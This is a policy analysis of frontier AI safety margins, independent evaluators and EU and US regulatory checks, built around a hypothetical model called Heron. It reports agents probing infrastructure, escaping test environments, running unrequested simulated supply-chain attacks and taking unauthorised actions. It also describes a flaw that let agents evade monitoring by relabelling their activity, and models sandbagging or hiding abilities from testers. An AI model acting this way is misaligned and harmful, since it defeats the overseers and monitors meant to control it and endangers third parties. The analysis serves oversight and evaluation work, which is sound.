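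OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full cyber abilities. This reduces risk because fewer people can misuse those abilities. But Astra has no capability margin left below the Critical tier, so its whole safety margin now depends on its safeguards and the choice of testers. OpenAI therefore has to allow for both failing, and the case for releasing Astra depends on how strong the evidence is that they work.

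Precautionary safeguards can also be hard to remove. METR's template presumes that any model that scores about as well as the 2025 models on biological benchmarks has reached the tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise. The trial by Hong and colleagues is such a study, but its interval reached 2.62, so it doesn't rule out a doubling of beginners' success, which a developer might count as significant help. With the same central estimate, a trial would need roughly 520 participants instead of 153 to bring the upper end below two. Until someone runs a study that large, developers have reason to keep the safeguards on, even though the models may give beginners little help.

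Filters and access checks also hinder legitimate biologists. This is acceptable while the safeguards only slow researchers down, but the trade-off would change if the only precaution left were to withhold the model entirely.

### Can a margin stand in for certainty?

The case for relying on margins is that a developer doesn't need to know Heron's exact ability. It needs to know only that Heron would stay below the limit even if every estimate were wrong by a plausible amount. The argument has two premises:

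1. The result, adjusted for the margin, is below the limit.
2. The margin is at least as large as the real error.

Anyone with the numbers can check the first premise, but checking the second requires knowing how large the errors tend to be. An engineer learns this by breaking many straps. An AI developer has few past assessments to learn from, and each concerned a different model. Even if ten forecasts had all stayed within their margins, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at a 95% confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that a margin holds at least 97.5% of the time, a developer would need about 119 forecasts without a failure (0.975^119 ≈ 0.05).

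A safety margin can't correct every error. Multiplying the score by 1.5 doesn't fix the result if Heron deliberately fails a test, or if nobody tested the route that criminals actually use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that thresholds should include margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. A margin does help with an unexpected gain in an ability the developer already measures, but not with an ability that no test covers, so the developer also needs open-ended testing and monitoring.

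So a margin can replace certainty about ordinary errors, such as those from a small sample or steady progress, if the developer has some record of how large they are. For errors whose size the developer can't estimate, it is safer to treat the tier as reached, because that requires no estimate.

**Combining worst cases.** One objection is that a developer that assumes the worst about every input will never release anything. The estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show how quickly pessimistic assumptions compound. The top of the confidence interval for its time horizon was 5 hours 50 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months, six months' growth plus METR's two-month head start multiplies that by four, to about 23 hours. METR's bound for April was 13 hours 25 minutes. Some of the difference may come from slower growth rates in METR's samples, but METR also varied the horizon and the growth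 rate together, and both are rarely at their worst in the same sample.

Combining the errors in this way is better than stacking them if they are largely independent, but errors that share a cause should be stacked. For example, a model that hides its ability from testers may also hide misbehaviour from the monitors the developer relies on after release, so both errors would occur together. A developer whose model fails the margin usually has to add the next tier's safeguards earlier, rather than withhold the model as the objection assumes. A wide margin stops the release only at the highest tier or where the safeguards don't exist yet.

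A developer under pressure to match a rival's launch could easily shrink its safety margin, since nothing visibly goes wrong when a company cuts one. In the worked calculation at the faster pace, the developer could easily find an argument for lowering the elicitation factor from 1.5 to 1.2. That would raise the highest acceptable result from 9.4 to 11.8 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol's best estimate of 11.3 hours would then pass.

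Stelling and colleagues compared the published frameworks of twelve companies with practice in other high-risk industries and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. To avoid such a race to the bottom, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring risk, but its current policy contains commitments that depend on what competitors do.

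The objection is a better reason to fix margins in advance than to abandon them. A developer that wrote its growth rate and elicitation factor into its Framework before testing would have to record and explain any later change to them. It could still choose generous numbers, but it would have to do so before seeing the result.

**Saturated tests.** A safety margin is meaningless if the test can't measure the capability levels the margin refers to. METR estimated the ceiling of its 2025 suite by imagining an agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. That agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that METR suspected were faulty. METR treated these figures as a low estimate of the ceiling, but an acceptable maximum of 14.7 hours would still have been close to the limit of what that suite could measure. METR has since added longer tasks.

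The 40-hour upper end for GPT-5.6 Sol is well beyond 16 hours, the longest horizon at which METR trusted its suite. It shows that the test could not rule out a very long horizon, but gives little information about the actual horizon. A developer in that position should stop adjusting the margin, because it needs harder tests. Until it has them, it should assume that the model has reached the tier.

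### What outsiders can see

Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often fail to incorporate the safety margins that regulatory documents such as the Code require. Companies send the full Model Report only to the AI Office, so outsiders can't easily check whether this has improved, and only the AI Office can challenge a vague margin.

Publishing the calculation would rarely reveal anything dangerous. For Heron's cyber risk, it would consist of the limit, the upper end of the measured interval, the growth and elicitation factors, the assumed failure rate of the safeguards and the date of the next assessment. None of these would help a criminal write an exploit. Other researchers could use them to redo the arithmetic and, six months later, compare the forecast with what happened.

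## Internal and external evaluators: independence and access

Heron's developer chooses the tests, judges the results and sets the safety margin. The Code usually also requires the developer to have outside evaluators test the model before release. How much these evaluators' findings add depends on how independent they are of the developer and how much they can examine.

### What each side does better

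The developer's team can test Heron on the company's computers months before anyone outside sees it. The team knows what Heron was trained on, which matters when a high score might come from memorised answers. It can also compare checkpoints from the same training run, as OpenAI did when it found that its agents had probed their infrastructure more often as training went on.

External evaluators have no launch date to meet, and a favourable finding is easier to believe from someone who gains nothing from the release. Some also know more about a particular risk than the developer does. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. External evaluators can also compare companies, as AISI does when it tests several developers' models on the same simulated network attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*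 (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR had Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answer a detailed questionnaire about capabilities, internal use and monitoring, and could publish its report without their approval.

Two teams that work separately can also compare their findings to estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose Heron's internal team finds 12 weaknesses in its filter and an outside team finds 8, of which 4 are on both lists. The internal team found half of the weaknesses the outside team found (4 of 8). If it also found half of all weaknesses, there are 12 / 0.5 = 24 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, so 8 remain. If all 8 of the outside team's findings had been on the internal list, the same calculation would give an estimate of zero remaining.

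Biologists use this method to count wild animals. It assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find, but both teams will probably find the easy ones first, so 24 is likely an underestimate. The method also fails if the external team sees the internal list before starting. The Code entitles that team to relevant past results, which save time, so a sensible compromise is to let them work without the list for the first week and then give it to them.

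### Who counts as independent

In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define an evaluator as *independent external* if it "has no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a similar test and adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company.

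The definition allows a developer to pay an evaluator, provided the evaluator does not depend on the developer. Suppose Heron's developer pays a firm €400,000 a year for testing, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. The report would reduce the firm's expected income by (0.9 − 0.5) × €400,000 = €160,000. That is 16% of revenue for a firm that earns €1 million a year, but 0.016% for one that earns €1 billion. The small firm would probably fail the Code's test, while the fee alone would not make the large one fail.

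A large firm may still have other business with the developer. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may well pass the Code's test, because a consultancy of its size can survive the loss of one partner. But a firm may want to please a partner even if it doesn't depend on it. The better standard is the one a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

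The Code requires the developer to provide an adequate compute budget for the evaluation, so a non-profit can't lose its independence merely by using free compute to test Heron. If it also ran all its other research on the developer's credits, it would be operationally dependent, because a dispute over one report could shut down those projects.

The state funds a government institute such as AISI, so the institute easily passes the financial test. When it tests by voluntary agreement, the developer can refuse access next time, but most evaluators are in that position. A government may also want the developer to invest in the country, or may use the developer's models. The definition misses these conflicts of interest because they don't make the institute dependent on the developer.

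Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. A literal reading of "operational dependence" might exclude them, because they can't do the work without the company's laptops and permissions. But the Code calls for a reading that serves its purpose, and on that reading the test is whether the company controls their conclusions. Long contact with the staff they assess could still make evaluators lenient. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and imposing a waiting period before they can join the company or a competitor. They acknowledge that few people have the relevant expertise, which makes these measures harder to carry out.

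Suppose a firm tests Heron for its developer in June, and in September the AI Office hires the firm to review Heron's Model Report. Working for the AI Office doesn't make the firm dependent on the developer, so it still meets the definition. But it would be checking its own work and judging a client. Its conflict-of-interest policy should bar it from reviewing any model it has tested and, for a time, any other model from the same developer.

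### What the Code requires

During a full assessment, a developer must have qualified outside evaluators test the model for systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. Appendix 3.5 exempts the developer if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the developer fails to find a qualified evaluator despite searching early (for instance, through a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notifying those it identifies.

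A developer that uses the second exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the earlier margin calculation, Heron's developer could accept a measured time horizon of up to 9.4 hours if it assumed that users might get 1.5 times that. Without an outside check on its elicitation, it might raise that factor to 2, which would lower the limit to 40 / (2.83 × 2) ≈ 7.1 hours.

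The Code doesn't specify what terms the public call must offer. A developer that offered no fee and demanded strict secrecy could fail to find an evaluator and then claim the exemption. It would have to justify the exemption in the Model Report, so the AI Office should ask for the text of the call.

To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and their own information-security procedures. If they need confidential business information, they must agree to protect it. In return, Samwald and colleagues require the developer to give them adequate:

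- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information, such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results;
- time, for which 20 business days is appropriate in most cases;
- compute and engineering support.

The developer must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, it could learn which questions they ask and prepare its next model for those questions.

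These limits leave Heron's developer little spare time. Its full assessment runs from 1 June to 1 July 2027. If the outside team starts on 1 June, its 20 business days end on 28 June, and the developer has three working days to study the results before it decides. To meet that start date, a public call would have to open by 4 May, even if choosing an evaluator and signing a contract took no time.

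Measure 3.5 requires the developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, again including its written reasoning and least restricted version. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing them. It may not retaliate, legally or technically, against their testing or publications if they follow certain rules, such as not intentionally disrupting the service or endangering the public. It may normally delay publication by at most 30 business days after learning of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only when exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk.

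Both protections appear only in the rules on monitoring after release. Evaluators who test Heron before launch have to negotiate equivalent terms in their contract, even though an awkward finding would harm the developer most at that stage. Extending Measure 3.5's protections to these evaluators would be a simple improvement.

### Do outsiders find what insiders miss?

The case for requiring outside evaluators rests on four claims: the developer has an interest in the result, outsiders find what insiders miss, they get enough access to do so, and their findings affect the decision.

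A developer has a clear interest in releasing a model because it earns money from the release. It also has reasons to find faults early. OpenAI, for example, said the Hugging Face break-in had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". But much of the harm from an accident falls on other people, so these reasons aren't enough to make the developer neutral. Outside evaluators have interests too, since they may want another contract or continued access. Organisations that sell or seek evaluation work also benefit when people think more of it is necessary.

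The best evidence that external evaluators find problems internal teams miss comes from a pilot in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues describe one in which the monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's activity and so removed it from monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so the external evaluator needed internal access to find it. One successful pilot can't establish how often external evaluators would find such flaws at other companies.

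AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, switched off. In a full simulation, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they rely on, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its assignment. It did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Those percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, in which case chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

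OpenAI had reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate security restrictions overall. This and AISI's result can both be true, because a model can behave better on average and worse in a particular situation. AISI ran its test in a simulation without the classifiers, so the result doesn't give a rate for ordinary use. But a developer relying only on the overall comparison would have missed a setting in which the newer model was more than four times as likely to misbehave.

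There is also evidence that insiders find a great deal once they look. Anthropic found its own three break-ins within a day, but it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Regular visits from outside evaluators would give companies a reason to check without waiting for an incident elsewhere.

### How much access outsiders get

Outside evaluators tested several major models released in 2026. AISI tested Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Astra, and METR tested a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, and the Code's 20 business days would give it more than that. Most outside tests have used an API, a remote connection through which the evaluator sends inputs to the model and receives its outputs.

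That arrangement can work well for capability tests but not for risks that arise inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the timeline of the break-in supports that conclusion, since the behaviour first appeared during training.

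On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting a permanent outside team with company laptops and permissions like those of the company's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support. Later that month, companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

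Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these agreements in detail. The table compares these arrangements with the two earlier visits.

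| Evaluator and company | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Part of the agent-monitoring system | Some supporting context removed |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | A small team, six days on site | Records of agents' activity, but no chance to question the model or directly examine infrastructure data | OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information |
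| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, ongoing | Roughly that of internal risk assessors | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Six people working for four months amounts to about 500 person-days, up from about 15 for the March pilot. Apollo will also test specific claims, such as that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions. It has to say whether the evidence supports each claim, which makes a vague verdict harder to give.

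Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's promise, because evaluators get the access each project needs rather than the general access an employee has. This limit matters most for problems nobody expected. METR can set its own priorities within its project, but the project covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's work, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work, is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve their models. Such help may make models safer, but an evaluator that helps repair a model shouldn't also judge whether the repair worked.

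Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working on site, which is that employees may mention undocumented problems.

### Who controls the published findings

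Companies can give evaluators access to almost everything and still control what the public learns. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more flexible. Anthropic is now developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the two higher tiers can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions. Anthropic could not rely on its lowest tier to meet Measure 3.5, which normally limits a delay in publication to 30 business days.

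METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under the new access, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic had described its redaction rights as narrow in October, but for this assessment it could redact any non-public information.

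Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. This concern is legitimate here, since rivals could use details of how a company speeds up its research. METR could also disclose which important evidence it had to leave out. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't judge whether they would have drawn the same conclusion, so they have to trust METR's judgement, though this is still better than having to trust Anthropic's alone.

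Charnock and colleagues propose stricter terms, under which evaluators would work continuously, have the same access as internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. The assessments would cover at least how internal agents are monitored and restricted, and whether models behave as intended throughout training and use. Two of the paper's eight authors, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, were vice-chairs for the Code's safety chapter.

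Permanent inspectors are normal in some other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and a US banking regulator keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Those inspectors have legal powers, whereas an AI company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for permanent access than for letting the company set the terms.

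### Do the findings affect decisions?

Outside findings have led to quick repairs. In the March pilot, METR found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI bypassed them. Such repairs disrupt a company much less than postponing a launch would, so they are weak evidence that an outside finding would stop a release.

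The Code requires the developer to explain in its Model Report whether and how evaluators' input informed the decision, but it doesn't give evaluators a veto. The AI Office would see if the developer had ignored a warning, provided that it received the evaluator's report. The developer has to include available outside reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a strict contract could keep part of a report from the AI Office. A developer that wants its assessment to be credible should exempt the AI Office from any such confidentiality terms.

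Findings can also be less useful if they come late. AISI published its Astra results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have known the results earlier, but customers did not. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

Charnock and colleagues recommend making a named senior employee formally responsible for responding to the findings, and sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. METR's public account of the March pilot describes no such procedure. In Heron's case, the developer could agree beforehand to suspend the release after a serious finding until the board has replied in writing. The company would still make the final decision, but ignoring the evaluators would leave a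 record.

### Industry objections

An unsigned 2025 paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to the terms for evaluators in an earlier draft of the Code. It argued that giving them sufficient time, engineering support, compute and "non-restrictive" access would go far beyond existing practice, in which companies gave selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It proposed that the Code accept other methods after release, such as independent research and bug bounties.

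The final Code partly meets this objection. It requires "adequate" access, allows security measures and lists bug bounties among its monitoring methods, but keeps the requirements for time and compute. Keeping them was right because a bug bounty on the released product can't measure what Heron does without its safeguards.

The security objection is stronger. Each outsider with access to a helpful-only model adds another account that a thief could steal, and a third party's faulty test environment contributed to Anthropic's break-ins. Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than remote access, because the company controls the devices, records what evaluators do and needn't send sensitive material over the internet. This protects against stolen accounts better than it protects trade secrets, since evaluators remember what they have seen. A waiting period before an evaluator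 can join a competitor would help. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised, whereas an AI company's own engineers may be free to join a rival immediately.

Companies also worry that an outside report could become evidence against them. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing evaluators. This is a stronger reason to require every frontier developer to accept evaluators than to exempt them all.

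The practical limit is the number of qualified evaluators. The Code's chairs expected 5 to 15 providers. If 15 providers each needed outside tests of four specified risks twice a year, that would make 120 evaluations. A team that spends 20 business days on each, plus some time to prepare and write up, might manage ten a year, so the work would take 12 full-time teams. If all of the more than 30 companies that the Commission questioned in August had a model that needed these tests, it would take at least 24 teams. The exemption for similarly safe models would reduce the number of evaluations, and evaluators could save time with standard contracts and shared methods. But if demand for evaluators grows faster than supply, more developers will be able to claim truthfully that they couldn't find an evaluator.

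## How regulators and auditors check a developer's assessment

Heron's developer picks its outside evaluators and negotiates their terms, but the AI Office can carry out checks without the developer's invitation. Some US states have also begun to write outside checks into law. People call several quite different activities an "audit", and each catches different mistakes.

### Three kinds of check

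A *document review* looks for gaps and contradictions in the developer's documents. A *process audit* compares those documents with what the staff did, using logs, messages and interviews. A *model evaluation* tests the model itself. Suppose Heron states in its Model Report that the model never got past step 9 in ten runs of a 32-step practice attack.

| Check | What the checker needs | What it might find | What it would miss |
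|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | The Model Report and the Framework | The safety margin allows for no progress before the next assessment | Errors and omissions that leave no contradiction on paper |
| Process audit | Run logs, internal messages, staff to interview | The team made 30 runs and reported the ten weakest | A badly designed test that everyone ran correctly |
| Model evaluation | The model, compute and skilled testers | With a better scaffold, Heron reaches step 22 | Whether the developer follows its own rules between tests |

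A developer can pass a process audit by following a poor Framework, so a promise of "an audit" gives little information unless the auditor states what the audit covers.

Document review is also weaker than it needs to be. If the developer scored 5% of an evaluation's runs wrongly, the Code's minimum of five random samples has a 23% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^5). Sixty samples would have a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for that many, and an expert might read the transcripts in a few days, much less time than repeating the evaluation would take.

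### The EU's sequence of powers

The European Commission's *Article 91* covers requests for documents and information. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The next step is to test the model, which the European Commission's *Article 92* allows on two grounds. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance, if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from its scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Only a compliance evaluation requires an earlier request for information. If the panel warned that a new scaffold let Heron take over hospital networks, the AI Office could consult the Board and start testing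 without first requesting information.

Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a *structured dialogue* with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards.

If the Commission has a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can demand further safeguards and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Under Article 101, it can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover is above €500 million, so if Heron's developer has a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €60 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the safety duties, obstructing an evaluation or misleading the AI Office.

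A fine of that size may not deter developers much on its own. If finishing the tests would delay Heron's launch and cost €20 million in sales, and the developer thinks skipping them carries a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine is €6 million and skipping them saves money. The expected fine would exceed the lost sales only if that chance were above one in three. Losing the whole EU market would cost far more, so the power to restrict a model is the stronger threat, if developers believe the Commission would use it.

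### Access and experts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The Commission can demand much more than the remote connection most outside evaluators get. It may request the model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. It may also request every level of access the developer's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline. The decision may also set a minimum speed, so a developer can't comply by providing a connection too slow to finish the tests. With Heron's parameters, the testers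 could fine-tune a copy to check for sandbagging, which they might not be able to do through an ordinary connection.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that could track its testers, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This keeps the test questions secret, but monitoring is also how people notice that a model has left its test environment, so the Commission's testers need their own monitoring whenever the developer's is off. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that when agents took unauthorised actions during AISI's cyber tests in July, AISI's security team spotted the traffic leaving the network and contained the incident within about an hour.

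The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it must consider:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources;
- contracts with the developer concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months;
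- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission.

Experts must also declare their interests, protect confidential material and remain independent throughout the appointment. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether the objection leads to removal, and it can do so only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria. This makes it hard for a company to delay an evaluation by challenging the expert.

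A firm that tested Heron in June and applied to check it for the Commission in September would have to account for the June contract. The regulation wouldn't automatically exclude the firm, because it only requires the Commission to consider such contracts. Excluding everyone who had a recent contract with any provider would rule out many of the people who know how to test frontier models. A better rule would bar experts from checking a developer that had paid them in the past year and treat contracts with its competitors case by case.

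The AI Office also wants to assess the outside evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, describes a proposed system for scoring these evaluators on qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal at a workshop in July and asked for clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office describes its views as provisional. Published scores would help developers find credible evaluators and make it harder for them to claim that they couldn't find one.

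Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another protected public interest, and evidence that on its face shows a breach. This lower standard of proof makes sense, especially for a model that anyone can download, because a recall can't retrieve copies people already have.

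The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from its end. A request for information or access restarts the five years, but the total normally cannot exceed ten. Heron's developer should therefore keep its run logs for much longer than the model is likely to stay on sale.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Wright and to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

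One set of questions, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. It covered how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. A second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Some news reports give that number for the safety questions, which makes the safety inquiry look broader than it was.

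The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

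Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that both companies had told the Commission about their July disclosures before making them public. Yet in November Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This seriously limits any check that starts from the developer's reports, because a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest one.

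Virkkunen described these requests as a first step that a formal investigation might follow, though some headlines called them an investigation. In early November the AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August questions.

Some lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, since they happened during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that these lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

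Under that interpretation, the AI Office can intervene only after a model escapes. For example, Heron's developer might test the unreleased Egret in a badly secured environment. The AI Office would have a case if Egret broke into a hospital's computer systems but not if nothing happened, even though the developer made the same mistake either way. The interpretation also fits poorly with the Code, which requires a developer to find the risks acceptable before it develops or uses a model any further. A court may eventually have to decide whether the interpretation is correct.

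### Staff, contracts and advisers

In July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff. Other counts range from 37 to about 40, and the highest is the latest. tportal reported that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The whole AI Office had 145 staff, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* suggests that supervision will probably require more than 150 people and attributes slow hiring largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which can't match AI companies' salaries.

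The European Commission buys some of the expertise it lacks, and has set aside roughly €9 million for contracts on risk modelling and evaluation. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a research non-profit, is among the contractors. The Commission says one part of the tender covers the safety and security of AI agents.

The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement and that the AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The panel can trigger an evaluation by issuing an alert, and the Commission can appoint panel members to carry one out. A member who pushed for the alert shouldn't run the tests, because they would be checking their own warning.

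The Commission has also opened a whistleblower tool, which costs little and could reveal some of what a process audit would. A member of Heron's team would know that the team had made 30 runs and reported ten, which an outsider would probably never learn from the Model Report.

By a rough calculation, 36 people could thoroughly review the full Model Reports from 15 providers and repeat a quarter of the outside tests those providers would need. This assumes that 12 people review documents, 12 test models and the rest do legal and other work. If each provider sends two full reports a year, the reviewers have 12 × 220 working days for 30 reports, or 88 person-days for each. If the testers form three teams and each completes ten evaluations a year, they could repeat 30 of the 120 outside tests.

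### Audits and assessments in the United States

American states have relied mainly on requiring developers to disclose their practices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, and it doesn't give the state a power to test models like the one in Article 92.

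However, California requires reports on internal use that the Commission's reading of EU law may not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Heron used too little compute to be covered, but the stronger Egret might have used enough. If it did, and if the developer earned enough, California would receive a summary of any such assessment of Egret, while the AI Office might have to wait until the model was released or escaped.

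California's legislators have also considered a registry of AI auditors. The public can use such a registry to see who offers audits, and the state can use it to collect complaints about bad ones. But it doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

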